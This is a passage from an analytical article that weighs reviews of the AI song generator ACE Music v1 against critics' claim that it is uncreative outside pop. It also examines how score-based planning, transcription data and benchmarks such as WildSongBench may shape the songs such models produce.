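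Three successful pieces are little evidence against a more reasonable version of the criticism, that the model often fails outside pop. A model that failed on 63% of unusual requests would still have a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row, so three successes rule out only failure rates above 63% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Keeping the better of two songs also makes success much more likely. The reviewer mentions this rule in the first round but doesn't say whether it applied to the unusual requests. Suppose that 60% of the model's songs in niche genres are good. A reviewer who makes three requests and judges the first song from each has a 22% chance of getting three good songs. A reviewer who keeps the better of two songs from each request has a 59% chance. The two would probably publish opposite opinions of the same model, even if both were careful and honest. The difference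 would be smaller if two songs from one request tend to share faults.

The comparison with Suno v6 has a similar problem. Even if the reviewer had preferred ACE Music v1's song in all three pairs, that result would barely help to tell whether the two models are equally good or ACE Music v1 has the 52.3% win rate that the ranking implies. It would happen one time in eight in the first case and about one time in seven in the second.

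One person could learn much more from a test in which a friend writes 20 unusual prompts, takes the first song from each model and hides the names. The listener would then record which song followed the prompt more closely and, separately, which was more surprising. If the same model won at least 15 of the 20 pairs on either question, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The result would reflect only one person's judgment, but that may be enough if that person is deciding which service to pay for.

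### Two other favourable articles

*登顶全球第一* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced), includes another favourable hands-on test. Its reviewer first asked for a song about old friends who drift apart and meet again by chance. The reviewer found the melody catchy and the lyrics vivid, and liked how the emotion built. They then wrote that a ballad wasn't enough to test the model, and that the real test was whether it could handle very different styles.

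The next song was a funk track about a perfect day off, in which the rhythm guitar, keyboard and slapped bass fitted together without crowding one another. In the K-pop song that followed, several voices took turns, and a low, taunting rap section fitted in well with them. These observations are more specific than most in 量子位, and the funk track suggests that the model's strengths extend beyond the lead vocal. But the ballad, the funk song and the K-pop song all fall within pop, so this praise is compatible with the criticism of the model's creativity outside it.

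机器之心 also gives ACE Music v1's lead more weight than DoNews does. Its reviewer points out that the 16-point gap between first and second place is larger than the 12-point gap between second and third. The DoNews columnist calls the lead small and attributes the win partly to chance. This view is more accurate, because both gaps are smaller than the ranking's margin of error for Suno v6.

The columnist adds that ACE Music v1 won on voices, its maker's speciality, and that the company has more work to do before it fully overtakes Suno. These reservations carry some weight because the column is otherwise celebratory and ends by inviting readers to applaud a Chinese model. But they concern the ranking, and the columnist reports no listening test and offers no opinion on whether the songs are original.

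The point about voices is plausible but incomplete. As 机器之心 notes, the vocal ranking also depends on lyrics, melody, emotion and arrangement. A company good only at synthetic singing would have trouble topping it, although excellent singing could make up for a fairly ordinary tune.

Neither hands-on review discloses a commercial tie to ACE alongside its tests, but that doesn't make them fully independent of the company. 量子位 uses ACE's showcase song and takes its training data figures from the company. 机器之心 repeats the claim that the team needed only 18 months, an arithmetic error that also appears in the other two articles. The three writers more likely worked from the same company material or from one another than made the mistake independently. Their opinions of the songs may still be their own.

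### Replies to the critics

The news coverage contains no known direct reply to the critics from ACE, musicians or other reviewers, such as a rerun of a critic's prompt or a challenge to the comparison with estrada. Musicians and users may have replied on Reddit or other forums, and the company may have replied on its own channels.

The 量子位 review, published four days after Decrypt's, includes a round of unusual requests. The reviewer presents the round as a way to surprise the model, not as a response to anyone, though it looks almost like an answer to Decrypt's review. The review also quotes an X user who wrote "R.I.P. Suno", but that is a reaction to the ranking and isn't evidence of how the model handles unusual prompts.

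ACE could answer the critics more convincingly than any of these writers has by asking the critics for their prompts, running each one ten times on ACE Music v1 and on Suno v6, and publishing every song. If most of ACE Music v1's songs followed the prompts, the critics would have to explain why theirs didn't. If only one or two in ten did, 量子位 and the critics could both have described accurately what they heard.

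## What the model's design and tests of related models suggest

ACE Music v1 writes a score before it generates audio, so the score is an obvious possible cause of the rigid structure that critics hear. Nobody is known to have tested this hypothesis on ACE Music v1, but researchers have tested parts of it on YuE2, a related song model.

### From prompt to score to audio

Most song generators turn a prompt directly into audio, according to 量子位, and a user who dislikes one chord in the result can't easily change it. ACE Music v1 uses symbolic planning, which the company calls Symbolic CoT, after the "chain of thought" that language models write before an answer. The process has four steps:

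1. The user supplies a prompt, with or without lyrics.
2. The model writes a score with notes, beats and chords.
3. The user or another AI system can edit the score.
4. The model makes the audio from the score.

Other AI systems can take part in the third step because a language model can read and change a symbolic score. ACE demonstrated this by asking Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a medley of Chinese-language pop classics from around 2000. Claude researched eight songs, including 晴天 ("Sunny Day"), selected their best-known choruses, gave them a common tempo and key, and arranged the transitions. It then used ACE Music v1 to turn the resulting 88-bar score into a five-minute recording.

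If those bars have four beats each and fill the whole five minutes, the tempo is about 70 beats per minute, a typical speed for a ballad. Each song gets about 11 bars, including its share of the transitions.

The medley shows that ACE Music v1 can perform a score from an outside source. Its form is slightly unusual because it strings together choruses from different songs instead of using verses and a repeated chorus. But the medley provides almost no evidence about the model's originality, because human songwriters wrote the melodies and Claude chose the parts that listeners already knew best.

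量子位 and DoNews describe Symbolic CoT only in outline, but M-A-P gives far more detail about YuE2, whose lead researcher, Ruibin Yuan, is also ACE's chief scientist. YuE2 first writes a score in ABC notation, a way of typing music as plain text. It then produces 25 codes per second of music to carry detail that is awkward to write in a score. Finally, it adds the fine acoustic detail and converts everything into stereo sound. According to *Music Circuit* (2026), the style words in a prompt can affect all three stages, so the word "reggae" could influence the chords as well as the sound of the bass.

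The results for YuE2 and the ACE-Step models do not transfer directly to ACE Music v1. YuE2 appears to be clearly weaker than ACE Music v1, which finished slightly ahead of Suno v6 in the blind listening ranking. Experts preferred Suno v6 to YuE2 by 59.3% to 31.6%, even though the researchers had kept the best of eight YuE2 songs for each prompt. The YuE2 tests also show the effects of symbolic planning only in that model, and ACE's version may behave differently.

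### What four bars of score contain

Here are four bars of an invented lullaby in C major, with four beats to the bar, at 72 beats per minute. The numbers in brackets are lengths in beats.

| Bar | Chord | Melody | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | G (1), E (½), F (½), G (2) | Snow on the roof |
| 2 | A minor | A (1), G (½), F (½), E (2) | Lamp in the hall |
| 3 | F | F (1), G (½), F (½), A (2) | Sleep till the thaw |
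| 4 | G | G (1), F (½), E (½), D (2) | No wind at all |

The score fixes the length at 16 beats, or just over 13 seconds, as well as the chords and every note of the tune. It does not specify whether the singer is a child or an old man, whether the accompaniment is a piano or a bowed saw, or whether rain is audible in the background.

Small shifts in timing are also hard to record. YuE2 learned from scores that place notes on a grid of quarter beats. At 72 beats per minute, each step lasts about 0.21 seconds, so if a singer deliberately reached "roof" 0.08 seconds late, the score would show the word as on time. Jazz musicians often divide a beat roughly two to one, which puts the second note between two steps of the grid. The scores also record pitch in whole semitones, so they leave out the notes between semitones that much Arabic and Turkish music uses. A piece made mostly of noise would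 have a nearly empty score.

YuE2's later stages can still add swing, noise or a rough voice that isn't in the score, because they learn from the recordings themselves. But the model can't use the score to plan these features, and an editor can't change them by changing the notes.

### Does a plan make songs rigid?

The case for the hypothesis is that a plan commits the model early, so a plan for a standard pop song will almost certainly lead to one. Once YuE2 has written a score, its recording follows that score closely. M-A-P generated two scores for each of 192 prompts and compared them with transcriptions of the finished songs. On a scale where 1 means identical, the melodies scored 0.95 and the chords 0.92. The tempo was within 8% of the plan about 99% of the time.

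A test with cover versions adds some support. The researchers transcribed 948 works and had YuE2 perform each one in contrasting styles. When the model had to follow the full score, its songs averaged 4.27 out of 5 for matching the requested style. This rose to 4.48 without the chords and 4.84 with no score at all. A fixed score made it harder to reach a new style, but these scores were transcribed from songs in other styles. When YuE2 composes for itself, it can fit the score to the request.

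A score can also specify odd metres and unusual forms, which counts against the hypothesis. An editor could give the lullaby five beats to the bar just by changing the time signature and holding the last word of each line for three beats instead of two. A plan without a chorus is just as easy to write down. Users of ACE Music's custom mode can set the melody and chords, so they could try something similar. If ACE Music v1 performed a five-beat tune correctly but never wrote one when asked, the weakness would be in how it composes rather than in how it turns a score into sound.

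Planning might even help outside pop. *Via Score to Performance* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents another model that writes a score first. The researchers blame several faults of existing generators, including poor generalisation, on trying to learn music theory directly from raw audio. If they are right, a model that plans should handle unfamiliar requests better than one that doesn't.

YuE2 can also work without a score, so M-A-P compared the two methods using the same model, prompts and lyrics. Experts had to hear at least 30 seconds of each song and weren't told which was which. They preferred the planned song in 49.3% of 211 judgments and the unplanned one in 34.6%, and the rest were ties. The planned song also led by 45.0% to 29.4% on musicality, which covered composition and artistic appeal, and by 39.0% to 21.0% in a separate comparison of chord progressions.

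This is the best available evidence against the idea that planning ruins songs, because dull compositions should have lost on artistic appeal. It isn't decisive, because the experts weren't asked about originality, and a conventional song can be very appealing. The overall result also combines 15 groups of genres, so a large benefit for pop could hide some harm in other genres, as in the blind listening ranking.

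In one pair of songs, planning reduced repetition. The verse of the planned song varied a four-note pattern, and the chorus brought it back an octave higher. The unplanned verse repeated the notes B, D, E and E four times with little change. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate the benefits of planning, so it shows only that a planned song can be less repetitive. The project's website, M-A-P's *Frontier Music with Symbolic Planning* (2026), has more examples and lets readers filter a selection of songs by whether YuE2 used a plan.

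The same experiments give a rough idea of how alike the songs are. When the researchers compared each score with the recording made from the other score for the same prompt, the similarity was only 0.22 for melody and 0.25 for chords, so YuE2 evidently doesn't write the same tune every time. But songs with different notes can still follow the same formula, and the tempos were within 8% of each other about 68% of the time. The researchers were checking that each recording followed its own score, so they didn't compare unplanned songs with one another. Without that comparison, it isn't clear whether planning makes songs more alike.

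### Where the scores come from

A narrower and seemingly more plausible hypothesis is that songs become rigid when a model learns to plan from scores that suit pop. Most recordings don't come with a score, so M-A-P built a transcription model, SheetSage2, to write scores for YuE2's training music.

SheetSage2 supports five metres: 2/4, 3/4, 4/4, 3/8 and 6/8. A recording with five beats to the bar has to go into the training data as something else, perhaps as alternating bars of three and two. ABC notation allows 5/4, so YuE2 could write it, but the model would have had no correctly labelled examples to learn from, and a request for a five-beat lullaby could fail for this reason alone.

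The material used to develop SheetSage2 also leans towards pop. It includes POP909, a collection of pop songs, and the Harmonix Set, which covers Western popular music, though the researchers added other material. They tested how often the finished system named the basic chords correctly:

- 90% of the time on songs from a rhythm game
- 84% on a collection drawn largely from pop and rock
- 64.5% on 113 jazz recordings

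Jazz harmony is difficult for other systems too, and SheetSage2 did better on it than the specialist system used for comparison, which reached about 59%. Still, YuE2 probably learned from less accurate musical scores for jazz than for pop, which could make its jazz plans worse. The listening tests didn't measure this.

ACE Music v1 may have learned from better scores. 量子位 doesn't explain where they came from, but they could be from ACE Studio's editing records, because musicians there work directly with notes. If many of those musicians work outside pop, ACE could have accurate scores for styles that SheetSage2 handles badly, but if most of them make pop songs, the scores could still be biased toward pop.

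### What WildSongBench rewards

The 192 prompts used to test YuE2 form a benchmark called WildSongBench. They are real user requests, 98 in English and 94 in Chinese. ACE Music v1 wasn't among the systems tested, but several models relevant to the dispute were:

| Model | Songs made per prompt | SongBench score |
|---|---|---|
| YuE2, best of eight | 8 | 6.96 |
| Suno v5 | 2 | 6.87 |
| YuE2 | 2 | 6.73 |
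| Suno v6 | 2 | 6.56 |
| Suno v6-wild | 2 | 6.42 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 2 | 6.01 |

The SongBench score is the average of seven software-generated ratings, which cover musicality, melody, arrangement, structure, instruments, mixing and vocals. None of them measures originality. A strange but successful song might do well on arrangement, or it might lose points because its structure is unfamiliar.

YuE2 also placed first partly because of how its songs were selected. The researchers picked the best of its eight songs mainly by SongBench's musicality rating, which is part of the final score. The fairer comparison with Suno is the setting in which each model made two songs, where YuE2 placed behind Suno v5.

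The software also ranks Suno's models differently from human experts. It places v5 well above v6, but when experts compared each model with the best-of-eight version of YuE2, they were almost evenly split between v5 and YuE2 and strongly preferred v6 to YuE2. M-A-P itself treats the experts' preferences as the main evidence. If the software can't correctly rank two versions of Suno for overall appeal, it is a poor guide to something as hard to measure as creativity.

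WildSongBench has a separate score for prompt adherence, which covers the voice, the number and type of singers, genre, mood, instruments, tempo and key, but not metre or form. The piano ballad in the earlier lullaby example would lose points for the missing saw, but none for its unwanted choruses or four beats to the bar. A model could therefore score high for adherence and still have the weakness that critics describe.

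### Suno's separate model for surprises

Suno sells v6 and v6-wild for different purposes, but Shulman also suggests using v6-wild to find ideas and then refining them in v6. Suno seems to see surprise as useful early in the work and reliability later.

There is a technical reason to expect a trade-off, though Suno doesn't explain how the two models differ. A generator typically gives each possible next step a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after three familiar chords it gives G a 70% chance, C a 20% chance and E-flat a 10% chance. Many generators have a temperature setting, and raising it makes unlikely choices more common. Raising it from 1 to 2 would change the chances to about 52%, 28% and 20%.

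At the higher temperature, the surprising E-flat is twice as likely, whether it would be the best moment in the song or sound like a mistake. A user who is willing to discard several failures can benefit from a high temperature, but someone who needs one usable song quickly probably wants a low one.

On WildSongBench, the drawbacks of using v6-wild look small. It scored 0.14 points lower than v6 on SongBench but almost the same on prompt adherence (4.59 out of 5 against 4.63). It made slightly fewer lyric errors and scored slightly higher for production quality. The SongBench gap could mean that its songs were a little worse, or that the software favours familiar ones.

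The benchmark can't show whether v6-wild produces more varied songs from the same prompt, because it kept only one song per prompt. The researchers chose whichever of two songs had fewer errors in the lyrics, so they may have thrown away some of the wilder results.

Suno's subscribers can switch models when they want more surprising songs. 量子位 mentions no setting on the ACE Music website that makes songs less predictable. Suno might therefore have an advantage for open-ended requests, even if its v6 model and ACE Music v1 were equally conventional.

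### What the ACE-Step reports admit

The technical report for the company's open model, *ACE-Step 1.5*, attributes the model's limits to the small size needed to run on home computers. It lists better support for diverse languages and musical styles as a goal for future work, which amounts to an admission that coverage is incomplete, but it doesn't name any genre in which the model is weak.

ACE-Step 1.5 plans its songs in less detail than YuE2 does. It sets the tempo, key, duration and structure before making the audio but doesn't write out the notes, so a written melody couldn't be the cause if its songs turned out to be rigid.

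The training method is a more likely source of conventional songs. ACE-Step 1.5 was trained on about 27 million samples, and its final stage used a selected 2 million. In that stage, the developers shifted the objective from diversity to following instructions more closely. This should help users who describe something unusual in detail, but it may do less for those who leave the style open and hope for a surprise.

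The developers say they selected the final samples to avoid overfitting to "dominant musical forms". They evaluated the model on prompts in 20 styles but reported only averages, with no scores for individual styles.

The user guide *ACE-Step 1.5 Ultimate Guide (Must Read)* tells users who dislike the results that their taste may lie outside the model's "average" and that they need to learn to guide it. This is reasonable advice for someone who gave a vague prompt, but it is less helpful to someone who described exactly what they wanted.

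In the first *ACE-Step* report, the developers are more open about faults. They admit that the model could follow requested styles more closely, and compare using it to a lottery because a good result may take several attempts. They report training it on about 1.8 million pieces, or 100,000 hours of music, in 19 languages, mostly in English. They removed low-fidelity recordings and live performances because these often contain unwanted noise.

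That filter probably improved the sound quality, but it would remove more of some kinds of music than others. Field recordings are an important source for many folk traditions, and free improvisation is often released as live recordings. The filter would remove very little studio pop. A model trained on the remaining music would have had fewer chances to learn the styles that critics now use to test for creativity.

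More training data can close some of these gaps. The developers trained an add-on called Rap Machine on rap and hip-hop, with an emphasis on Chinese songs. They report that it pronounces Chinese more clearly and follows hip-hop conventions more closely, but they give no figures. If ACE Music v1 is weak in some genres, extra training in them might help even if its use of scores stays the same.

The same report includes a rare direct test of originality, in which 32 people rated songs blind for "innovativeness", defined as originality in style, timbre and structure. ACE-Step scored about 82 out of 100, and Suno v3 scored between 70 and 75. Both models are now old, and ACE-Step's developers ran the test. The listeners may also have struggled to separate originality from general enjoyment. ACE-Step's scores for musicality, emotion and sound quality were similar, all between 78 and 85, and Udio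 v1, another song generator, scored below 15 on everything.
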